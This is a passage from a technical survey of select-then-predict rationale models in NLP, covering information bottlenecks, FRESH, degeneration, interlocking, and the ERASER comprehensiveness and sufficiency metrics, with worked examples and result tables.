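A length penalty always favors fewer words, and its effect depends on a weight that researchers must find by trial. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, set a target directly. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of the input that keeps as little information about the input as possible, and as much as possible about the label. Here the bottleneck is a selection of sentences, and the loss is approximately

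prediction loss + β Σ_j KL(p_j, π)

where p_j is the probability of keeping sentence j, π is the target share, and

KL(p, π) = p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

This term is zero when p equals π and grows as p moves away from π in either direction. With a target of 0.2, a sentence kept with probability 0.9 adds 1.15, and one kept with probability 0.01 adds 0.18. The selector can still favor an important sentence if the gain in prediction outweighs this penalty.

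Paranjape and colleagues compared this with a length penalty that applied only above the target. Both models used BERT, and the prediction scores are F1 in percent.

| Dataset | Target share | Share kept, length penalty | Share kept, bottleneck | Prediction, length penalty | Prediction, bottleneck | Prediction, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
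| MultiRC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 91.0 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 52.1 |

The bottleneck met its targets, while the length penalty fell far short on three datasets. The bottleneck also predicted modestly better. Both methods kept the same fixed share of sentences at test time, so this improvement came from learning to rank sentences better, not from showing the predictor more text.

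Human rationales for a quarter of the training examples closed most of the remaining gap on FEVER (88.8) and MultiRC (66.4), but not on Movie Reviews (85.4).

### FRESH: three models trained separately

The designs above train the selector and the predictor together, and each depends on the other. A selector learns little from a predictor that cannot yet predict, and a predictor learns little from a poor selection. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, broke this dependence with a method called FRESH, which trains its models one after another:

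1. An ordinary classifier learns to predict labels from full texts. A feature attribution method, such as attention weights or gradients, then scores every word. In a film review, "Amazing acting and script" might score highest.
2. A simple rule turns the scores into a selection. It takes either the k highest-scoring words or the run of k consecutive words with the highest total. Researchers can use this selection directly or train an extraction model to imitate it.
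3. A new classifier learns to predict labels from the selected words alone. It never sees a full text, in training or in use.

The scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful. If attention scores don't reflect how the first classifier makes its predictions, the rationale may be poorly chosen, but it is still the only text the final classifier receives. The dispute over attention therefore matters less here.

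Jain and colleagues tested the method on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST, sentences from film reviews), AG News (news articles sorted by topic) and three datasets that are also in ERASER. For one of those three, Evidence Inference, they used only the abstracts of the articles. The table shows each method's macro F1, averaged over several runs, under the better of the two selection rules.

| Method | SST (20% of words kept) | AG News (20%) | Evidence Inference (10%) | Movie Reviews (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
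|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Bastings and colleagues' design | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |
| FRESH with attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| FRESH with gradients | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

With the better of its two scoring methods, FRESH came within 0.05 of the full-text classifier on every dataset except SST, where sentences average 17 words, so only three or four remain after selection. FRESH was also more stable than the REINFORCE model. On SST, five REINFORCE runs that differed only in their random starting point scored between 0.47 and 0.84, while FRESH with attention scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

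The poor results for Bastings and colleagues' design are harder to interpret, because it beat REINFORCE in their own experiments. Jain and colleagues rebuilt it on BERT without searching for good settings, and they suggest that zeroing word vectors may disrupt training in models like BERT. Both joint designs tended to select all of the text or none, so Jain and colleagues forced the selections to the required length before prediction. The table is good evidence that FRESH is easier to train, but weak evidence that differentiable masks are worse in principle.

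### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as "faithful by construction". Its predictor receives only the words in the rationale, so no other word in the text can contribute directly to the prediction. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this guarantee "certification of exclusion", which is a more exact name. The guarantee holds for every input, however complicated the predictor is, and doesn't need to be tested by deleting words.

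For a model to predict only from the words it shows, the other words have to be removed early enough. As with attention weights, a vector from a late layer can carry information from other words, including those that a mask then appears to remove. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) makes this point about images and describes a model that masks the image before the predictor processes it. Paranjape and colleagues apply their mask in every layer of the predictor for the same reason.

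The guarantee also covers only the text from which the model selects. In question answering, Paranjape and colleagues always show the predictor the question, as do Jain and colleagues. The predictor could therefore answer from the wording of the question alone, even though the model displays a sentence from the passage.

Excluding the other words does not show that every selected word affected the prediction. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) states that the design guarantees that the selected features are the ones used for the prediction. This is too strong, because a predictor can ignore most of what it receives. Jain and colleagues more carefully acknowledge that FRESH does not explain why it selected a particular rationale or how the predictor used it.

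An error by Paranjape and colleagues' model illustrates the second gap. The model had to check the claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking" against a text about forced labour, and it judged that the text supported the claim. The researchers suspect that it treated "forced" and "unforced" as the same word. The rationale can show which sentence the predictor read, but not whether it confused the two words.

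The selector reads the whole text, so its choice of words can carry information about the words it left out. In the failure known as degeneration, that choice reveals the label.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the new predictor that FRESH trains in its last step. A hospital that wants to understand a classifier it already uses cannot get this guarantee from FRESH.

### Pretrained and large language models since 2025

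Much recent work keeps Lei and colleagues' two parts but builds them from pretrained language models. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) does this with nearly the same loss, but penalises departures from a target length. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) trains the selector to find the parts of the input that the network's weights can use. It reports that the usual aim, finding words that reproduce the prediction, gives diminishing returns during the search for a rationale.

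Dai and Goebel address the mutual dependence of selector and predictor, which they find especially harmful in small models. They train a select-then-predict model on BERT, then use it to teach smaller versions of BERT. Each small model learns from the training labels and also learns to match the larger model's predicted labels and its probability of keeping each word. During training, their model either keeps or drops each word but calculates the gradient as if the choice had been smooth. On film reviews, with a target of keeping 10% of the text, the teaching improved the small models' accuracy. One small model had misclassified a review because of negative remarks about a television adaptation of the film, but classified it correctly after learning from the larger model's rationales.

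Liu and colleagues report that their select-then-predict method achieved results comparable to or better than those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. That model is small by 2026 standards, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would do against the strongest models.

Large language models can also supply the training data for the selector. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), three large language models label the sentences in a report that support particular findings. A smaller model, the selector, learns from these labels to extract such sentences word for word, and a separate classifier makes the prediction. This is close to FRESH, with language models in place of attribution scores. The study tests the classifier on the extracted sentences alone and on those sentences plus the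 full report. Only the first version guarantees that the prediction uses just the sentences shown, because in the second the classifier can use anything in the report.

*CASE* (2026) applies a similar restriction to a chain of thought. After Llama-3.1-8B has written its reasoning, the method hides part or all of the question, so that the model has to rely more on the reasoning for its answer. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, hiding more of the question steadily raised two of the paper's measures of reliance on the reasoning. Hiding part of the question also raised accuracy above the 71.8% the model reached with the whole question visible. Hiding all of it comes closest to select-then-predict, but this reduced accuracy, partly because it also hid the statement the model had to judge. When only part of the question is hidden, the answer may still come directly from the part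 that remains.

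## Why can such a model still hide its reasons?

In a select-then-predict model, training rewards the selector for any selection that helps the predictor, even if the label is signaled by which words are selected rather than by their meaning. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this failure degeneration and illustrates it with a toy case. Suppose every text is labeled 0 or 1, and the full text is always enough to determine the label. The selector identifies the label, then keeps only the first word if it is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. Dropped words leave blanks, so the predictor can infer the label from the kept word's position.

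For the review "pretty amber colour but dull smell", which has the label 1 for look, the rationale would be "smell". This explains nothing, yet it meets the usual criteria. It is sufficient, because the predictor does as well with this one word as with the full text, and it could hardly be shorter. It even scores better on Lei and colleagues' cost function. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, as before, one word and one break give a cost of 0.03 if the prediction is exact, whereas "pretty amber colour" had a cost of 0.06.

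Yu and colleagues found signs of degeneration when they trained Lei and colleagues' design to judge a beer's look using only sentences about its look. One negative review calls the beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross" and compares it to swamp water. The model's rationale was "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". In a positive review that describes a huge head and thick lacing, it selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews start with the beer's colour, so the selector may have used some colour words to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read every word. This evidence suggests degeneration but doesn't prove it, because colour may be real evidence of how much a reviewer likes a beer's look, and a selector that merely chose weak evidence would also lose accuracy.

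### A third player

In the toy case, nearly all the useful words stay in the complement. Yu and colleagues therefore added a demand that the complement should be a worse guide to the label than the rationale:

H(Y | complement) ≥ H(Y | rationale) + h

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about the label Y that remains after reading the words in question, and h is a margin that the researchers choose. To enforce the demand, they trained a third player, a second predictor that reads only the complement. If L_p is the first predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's loss, the selector minimises

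L_p + λ_g max(0, L_p − L_c + h) + penalties for too many words or breaks

Both predictors learn to predict the label as well as they can, so the selector cooperates with the predictor that reads the rationale and competes with the complement predictor. With h = 0.5, for example, a position code might give L_p = L_c = 0.1, which makes the middle term 0.5. If the rationale includes all the evidence, the complement predictor can only guess between two labels, so its loss rises to about 0.69 and the middle term falls to zero.

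Yu and colleagues prove that a selection rule minimises this loss if its rationales are sufficient, stay within the length limits and meet the condition on the complement, because each term is then at its lowest. A powerful enough predictor can reduce its loss to the uncertainty about the label that remains given its input, so L_p is lowest when the rationale is as informative as the full text. The other terms are zero when their conditions hold.

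The theorem assumes that both predictors are that powerful. It also applies only if some selection meets all the requirements at once. A long review that repeats its verdict ten times may have no such selection, because no short rationale can include all the evidence. Finally, the theorem concerns the lowest possible loss and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### Giving the selector the label

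Yu and colleagues also wanted to improve accuracy. A selector given only the text may fail to identify the label it has to justify, so they trained an ordinary classifier on the full text and gave the classifier's predicted label to the selector as an extra input.

Giving the selector a label makes degeneration easier when there is no third player, because the selector only has to pass that label on rather than extract it from the text. It can do this with a single token, for example a full stop for positive and a comma for negative. For the swamp-water review, the rationale without the third player was ". looks", "no" and "no". With the third player added, the rationale was "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

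The table compares the versions on two sets of beer reviews, with all figures in percent. The mixed reviews discuss several aspects of a beer, and the models kept 10% of the words. The precision figures use the same human labels as Lei and colleagues' experiments. The look-only reviews contain only the sentences about look, and the models kept about eight words.

| Model | Accuracy, mixed reviews | Precision, mixed reviews | Accuracy, look-only reviews | Accuracy from the complement, look-only reviews |
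|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| With third player | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| With predicted label | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| With both | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |
| Full text | 87.6 | – | 87.1 | 51.3 |

Selecting rationales with the predicted label raised accuracy almost to that of the full text, the highest among the select-then-predict models compared. But the complement, the text outside the rationale, predicted the label nearly as well as the full text. The rationales had therefore left out most of the evidence, which accuracy alone would not show. Adding the third player made the complement much less predictive, though it still gave 73.6% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for an empty text. The third player improved the original design only slightly.

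Two people also guessed the sentiment of look-only reviews with the rationales blanked out. They were right 63.5% of the time when the rationales came from the original design and 58.0% when they came from the version with both additions, where chance is 50%. In another test, finding related questions on a technical help forum, the complement remained almost as useful as the rationale (46.1 against 48.6 on a ranking score with a maximum of 100). Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the many informative words in each question, the situation the theorem doesn't cover.

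### Interlocking

A rationale can also be poor when the selector and predictor share no hidden code. The predictor learns only from what the selector passes to it. If the selector favors a weak sentence early in training, the predictor gets good at using that sentence and stays bad at using a stronger one that it rarely receives. Switching to the stronger sentence would then raise the loss, so the selector keeps choosing the weak one. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this interlocking and illustrates it with a text of two sentences, the first of which is more informative. The table gives the loss for each combination.

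| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1. But if training has reached the combination with a loss of 2, changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

Yu and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Let π be the selector's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each sentence, and let L*(π) be the loss once the predictor has adapted to that policy as well as it can. For any two policies and any β between 0 and 1,

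L*(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂) ≥ βL*(π₁) + (1 − β)L*(π₂)

In other words, L* is concave. The left side uses one predictor for a mixture of two policies, while the right side uses a specialised predictor for each policy, and specialised predictors cannot do worse than a shared one. In the example, a selector that picks each sentence half the time has a loss of at least 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, and the loss may well exceed 2. If it does, the loss rises at first as the selector shifts from always picking sentence 2 to always picking sentence 1, and gradient training, which lowers the loss in small steps, never makes that shift.

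Soft attention can avoid this trap because the predictor receives a weighted mix of both sentences and keeps learning about each. Under certain conditions its loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the best weights may favor the less informative sentence, since the predictor can still use the more informative one.

The proposed fix, A2R, combines the two. During training, a second predictor reads the whole text, weighted by the selector's probabilities. The selector learns from this predictor's loss and from a penalty on disagreement between the two predictors. After training, only the predictor that reads the selected words remains, so the final prediction is still guaranteed to come from a predictor that cannot read the other words.

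To test A2R, Yu and colleagues deliberately gave training a bad start by fitting the predictor, before joint training, to the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about look and rarely relevant to smell or palate. After 20 passes over the data, the original design went on to select the first sentence for smell in 80.5% of reviews, and A2R did so in 41.5%. For palate the figures were 100% and 97.0%, so A2R failed as well. A version guided purely by soft attention also failed on palate, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from.

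With a normal start, A2R raised token F1 against the human rationales from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell. It made almost no difference for look, which had shown no severe interlocking.

### The unexplained selector

Even if training avoids both failures, the rationale may not contain the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is "disappointed" that the film is so short. A model has learned that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed" is. But its selector has also learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector therefore predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The rationale looks reasonable, and the predictor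 does use it, yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. Such a model makes a prediction before it selects the rationale, chooses words that suit that prediction, and then predicts again from those words.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build such a model deliberately. An ordinary classifier first labels the full text. A selector then keeps the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a predictor learns to recover the label from that selection. The result is as accurate as the classifier and no easier to understand. The selector could be disguised by having it keep the three most positive words for a positive label and the three most negative words for a negative one. A single neural network could then learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, and from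 outside it would look like any other selector.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the third player would not prevent this, because the selector could output all the real evidence plus the one-or-two-word cue, and the predictor could use only the cue. Their cue might be detected, since selected words leave blanks in the complement and the third player could learn to use those blanks. But their objection still holds if the cue depends on which harmless word the selector adds rather than on its position, because such a cue would be much harder to detect.

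These are constructed cases, and the evidence from trained models is weaker. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On news articles with four topics, where chance is 25%, it was right 41.4% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design, 42.4% for Bastings and colleagues' and 35.4% for FRESH. The positions evidently carry some information about the decision, but this could happen without the model hiding its reasons, for example if sports reports tend to put their evidence earlier than business reports do. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the result doesn't prove that the predictors use this information, but argue that nothing in the design prevents them from doing so.

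Zheng and colleagues instead tested whether people can understand the selector. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". When the predicted label stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for Bastings and colleagues' design and in 22.6% for Lei and colleagues'. In Bastings and colleagues' design, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten of a model's decisions and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what they would get by guessing. An unstable selector isn't necessarily hiding anything, but people who can't predict its choices can't vouch for its reasons.

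### What the guarantee covers

A defender of these models can reply that the guarantee only covered what the predictor saw. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves report that the literature calls a highlight faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. Even the one-word rationale "smell" meets that standard.

The guarantee is somewhat useful in this narrow form. A reader who sees "disappointed" knows that the predictor would give the same answer to any other review reduced to that word in the same place, and can object that the word is too weak to justify the answer. However, Yu and colleagues claim more when they write that unselected input has "no contribution to prediction". That is true only of the predictor, because "Iran" changes the model's output by changing what the predictor receives. A company therefore cannot rely on the guarantee to tell whether its hiring classifier uses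 an applicant's sex, since the selector could respond to the applicant's sex and pass on only neutral words.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor decides from the full text, the selector then looks for words that support the decision, and a final check confirms that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. Because the predictor decides first, the selector cannot make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words. The drawback is that the rationale is only supporting evidence, and any other word may also have influenced the decision. Zheng and colleagues object that a model's output may be arbitrary when words are missing from the text, as they are in the final check. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by also training the predictor on randomly highlighted texts.

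### Words that merely correlate with the label

In the palate experiment, the original design selected the first sentence every time and still got 75.6% of the labels right, although people had marked the first sentence as relevant in only 0.2% of reviews. This is possible because reviewers who like a beer's look tend to like its other qualities. Select-then-predict training usually looks for the words with the highest mutual information with the label:

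I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The mutual information between the selection Z and the label Y measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y, so a word that merely correlates with the label can score highly. The problem is then in what the model has learned. A rationale that shows such a word accurately reflects what the predictor uses, and it helps a developer notice the problem.

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) proposes judging words by what happens when they are removed. Removing a review's remarks about look changes the predicted rating for look, but removing its remarks about smell does not, because the remarks about look are still there. A criterion based on this difference treats correlated words like noise, and on six datasets it improved overlap with human rationales by up to 10.4% over recent competitors. The criterion depends on the relevant remarks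 being clear enough to settle the rating. If a reviewer is vague about look, the remarks about smell add information, and removing them changes the prediction too.

Liu and colleagues point out that a selector can create a correlation between a token and a label even when the data contain none. Suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and full stops are equally common in both. If the selector shows the predictor only a full stop for 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, then 90% of the reviews shown this way are positive. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which rewards the selector for showing it. In one hand-picked example from their work, the entire rationale for a positive prediction was ".".

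Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on random selections of 10% of the words in beer reviews. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, whereas a classifier trained on full texts reached about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns. Some of the 95% may be memorisation, since the predictor did much worse on new reviews, and the 58% may be too low, because the classifier had not been trained on fragments. But if a predictor can fit almost any selection of words, training does little to steer the selector towards real evidence.

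Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that picks words to make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor to give each label equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. On beer reviews, with 10% of the words kept, this raised the original design's overlap with human rationales from 48.8 to 57.8 for the beer's look, and by about three points each for smell and palate. The attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, which is what random answers would give.

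### Do newer designs remove these failures?

Methods designed to prevent this kind of hiding mostly just reduce it. *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) introduces G-RAT, which aims to stop the selector from signalling the answer to the predictor through the positions of the words it selects. A guide model reads the full text and gives each word an attention score with random noise added, and the selector learns to follow these scores early in training. The noise makes it harder for the selector to maintain a precise code. Later in training, the predictor learns to match the guide's predictions.

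To test this, they first trained a selector to reveal the label by whether it kept the first token, and stopped when this signal predicted the label with a chosen accuracy. They then switched to normal training to see whether it would correct the selector. The table shows the token F1 against the human rationales after normal training, in percent.

| Accuracy of the code at the start | Smell, Lei and colleagues' design | Smell, G-RAT | Palate, Lei and colleagues' design | Palate, G-RAT |
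|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% | 43.1 | 71.9 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| About 75% | 1.9 | 58.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| About 80% | 2.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

G-RAT tolerates a stronger code than the original design, but it also eventually collapses. In the worst case for palate, its predictions were still 86.9% accurate. Such a bad start is artificial, so the test measures how well a method recovers from a code, not how often one would arise.

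Interlocking is the one failure that researchers can remove, by not training the selector and predictor together. FRESH does this, but its selector depends on attribution scores and learns nothing from the final predictor. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) lets the selector learn from the predictor by using a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of random selectors. It keeps each selector fixed while training a new predictor for it from scratch, so no selector is paired with a predictor that has already adapted to another selector's poor choices. The selectors that do best on prediction and brevity are the most likely to survive and to be recombined with small random changes, and the process then repeats with the new population.

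On social media posts labelled for hate speech, this method scored 42.6 for overlap with human rationales, against 36.2 for G-RAT, its best competitor. Its classification F1 was lower (69.7 against 73.9), and a run took about 78 minutes instead of four, even though no post was longer than 30 tokens. Ruggeri and Signorelli left out the beer and hotel reviews that most of this research relies on because they found texts shared between the training and test data, small test sets and only one annotator per text. These flaws also weaken much of the evidence for the other remedies.

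Removing interlocking did not stop the selector from signalling the label to the predictor. For posts without hate speech, the genetic method learned to select nothing, so an empty rationale gives away the label. Jacovi and Goldberg had listed such default labels among the ways a selector can pass on a decision. Ruggeri and Signorelli also tested the method on random strings, each containing one of the patterns "aba", "baa" and "abc". They designed the patterns so that a predictor would need all three characters to identify the label. The method selected 2.3 characters on average and still scored 99.0% on classification, so the predictor must have got some of its information from which characters the selector chose.

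## How are sufficiency and comprehensiveness measured?

Most classifiers read the whole text, so their design doesn't guarantee that a rationale shows which parts they used. Feature attribution can still produce rationales for these classifiers, and ERASER tests them with two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how removing words changes the model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the scores to select-then-predict models because they considered those models inherently faithful. That judgment was too generous, since the selected text may not reveal why the selector chose it.

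### The two formulas

Let m(x)_j be the probability that model m gives to label j after reading text x, where j is the label it predicts for the full text. If r is the rationale and x∖r is the complement, then

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Suppose a classifier is 0.90 confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence in "positive" falls to 0.35 when the rationale is removed from the review, and to 0.85 when it is given only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so this one does well on both.

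The label j stays fixed throughout. If there are only two labels, the classifier would classify the review as negative with 0.65 confidence once the rationale is removed, but the formula still uses the 0.35 for "positive". Because j is the predicted label, not the gold label, the scores also work when the model is wrong.

Either score can be negative. If a method highlights "the ending drags" in a positive review, removing those words might raise the model's confidence in the positive label from 0.90 to 0.95, which gives a comprehensiveness of −0.05. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since the words supposedly supported the prediction.

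Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident given the rationale alone than given the full text. In an example from Kamp and colleagues, people had highlighted "the greatest family-oriented" in a film-review sentence, and the model gave "positive" a higher probability for those words than for the full sentence. By the usual convention, this is an excellent score. But the words outside the rationale lowered the model's confidence, so the rationale omits words that influenced the model.

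### When the two scores disagree

Suppose a review calls a film "brilliant" in its first line and again in its last, and a model is 0.90 confident in its prediction from the full review. If the rationale contains only the first "brilliant", the model may be 0.88 confident from that word alone, for a sufficiency of 0.02. With that word removed, the second "brilliant" may keep the confidence at 0.89, for a comprehensiveness of 0.01. The low comprehensiveness shows only that the model didn't need the first "brilliant" to be nearly as confident, and the model may still have used the word when it was there.

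The opposite can happen when a prediction needs several pieces of evidence together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a lending example of each case. In the first, a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is unfavourable, so when both are, either one is enough for the penalty and removing just one changes nothing. In the second, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score. Neither adds anything alone, so removing either one removes the whole 4.

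Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reader can take a rationale as a claim that the prediction depends on these words or as a claim that these words are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests for dependence, and sufficiency tests for support. They show that the two scores can rank the same pair of rationales in opposite orders, and conclude that the choice of score has to depend on how the rationale will be used. American lenders, for example, must tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. If either of two problems would have led to the refusal on its own, naming one gives a sufficient reason, but an applicant who corrects only that problem will be refused again.

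### From word scores to an average

The formulas need a definite set of words, but feature attribution gives every word a score. ERASER's simpler solution is to take the k highest-scoring words, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. This takes little computation, but the result depends on k.

DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average over several lengths, an idea they took from tests of image classifiers. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and record each fall in confidence. If r_k is the set of words removed at step k, and there are B steps, the average is

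1/(B + 1) × Σ [m(x)_j − m(x∖r_k)_j], for k from 0 to B

For a 200-word review with an original confidence of 0.90, the results might be:

| Words removed | Confidence afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Top 1% (2 words) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Top 5% (10 words) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Top 10% (20 words) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Top 20% (40 words) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Top 50% (100 words) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

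The drops add up to 1.32. The published formula counts step 0, where no words have been removed, so it divides the total by six and gives 0.22. Dividing by the five steps that remove words would give 0.26, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the researchers averaged in the same way. Sufficiency is averaged in a similar way, with the model reading only the top 1% of words, then the top 5%, and so on.

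The average is higher for methods that rank the decisive words first, because those words are missing at all five steps. Another method might produce falls of 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on the same review. Its average would be 0.48, even though both methods produce the same fall once half the text is removed.

An average of 0.22 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because deleting half of a review at random will usually lower confidence too. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored the words at random ten times and averaged the results. If random deletion scored 0.07 on the review above, only 0.15 of the first method's 0.22 would come from its ranking of the words.

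*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which concerns hate speech detection, offers another way to avoid the cutoff. It supplements the two scores with "soft" versions that perturb words according to their weights instead of deleting a fixed set.

### ERASER's results

The table gives average comprehensiveness, then average sufficiency, for three attribution methods and for random scores. Within each row, all the methods explain the same classifier.

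| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
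| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on every dataset except Evidence Inference. It has some advantage because it scores words by changing the text and observing the output, which is close to how the two metrics work.

Attention matched the human highlights on Movie Reviews much better than LIME did, but its comprehensiveness there is lower (0.129 against 0.187). The sufficiency scores add little to this comparison, since they are nearly the same (0.097 and 0.093) and the test set has only 200 reviews.

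The gap between agreement and influence is even larger on Evidence Inference. Attention scores 0.506 for agreement with people (the area under the precision-recall curve), against 0.014 for random scores, but removing the words it ranks highest leaves the model's average confidence almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence against attention than it looks, because even the best attribution method has a comprehensiveness of 0.046, so there was little influence for any method to find. The model was also weak. The clinical articles were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of network, which reached an F1 of only 0.429. An average near zero can also hide rises in confidence on some texts that cancel falls on others.

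On FEVER, attention is practically indistinguishable from the random baseline. On e-SNLI, its sufficiency is 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words, although its comprehensiveness is slightly better than random. One possible reason is that the model has to compare two sentences, and the words with the most attention may come mostly from one of them. The texts are also very short, averaging 16 tokens, so 5% of a text is less than one token and 10% is between one and two. At several of the steps, the model therefore has to judge a sentence pair from almost no text, which probably helps explain why every method has poor sufficiency on e-SNLI.

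The two scores also rank methods differently in practice. On five of the seven datasets, gradients have better comprehensiveness than attention but worse sufficiency. The differences in sufficiency are small, between 0.009 and 0.015, but they are all in the same direction.

### What a score supports

A comprehensiveness of 0.55 means that this model's confidence in this label falls by 0.55 when these words are removed. It does not show how the model used the words, or rule out the influence of other words. The main objection to both scores is that some of the fall may occur because the model handles text with gaps poorly, not because evidence was lost.

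The scores are safest to use for comparing attribution methods on the same model and texts. Kamp and colleagues point out that a high or low sufficiency score has no clear meaning on its own. When they scored human highlights on six datasets, sufficiency was generally positive for BERT but negative overall for ModernBERT, a more recent model of similar size. The highlights were the same, so the difference came from how the models reacted to losing the surrounding words. Kamp and colleagues suggest calling the score "contextual impact" instead.

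A model's starting confidence also limits its scores, since confidence of 0.55 cannot fall by 0.60. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, reduce this problem by comparing each change with the effect of blanking out the entire text. Apart from a rule that sets negative changes to zero, their scores amount to

normalised comprehensiveness = (full − without rationale) / (full − blank)

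normalised sufficiency = (rationale only − blank) / (full − blank)

where each term is the model's confidence in its original label. If the classifier in the first example gave "positive" a probability of 0.20 for a blank text, normalised comprehensiveness would be 0.55/0.70 ≈ 0.79 and normalised sufficiency would be 0.65/0.70 ≈ 0.93. For both of these scores, higher is better.

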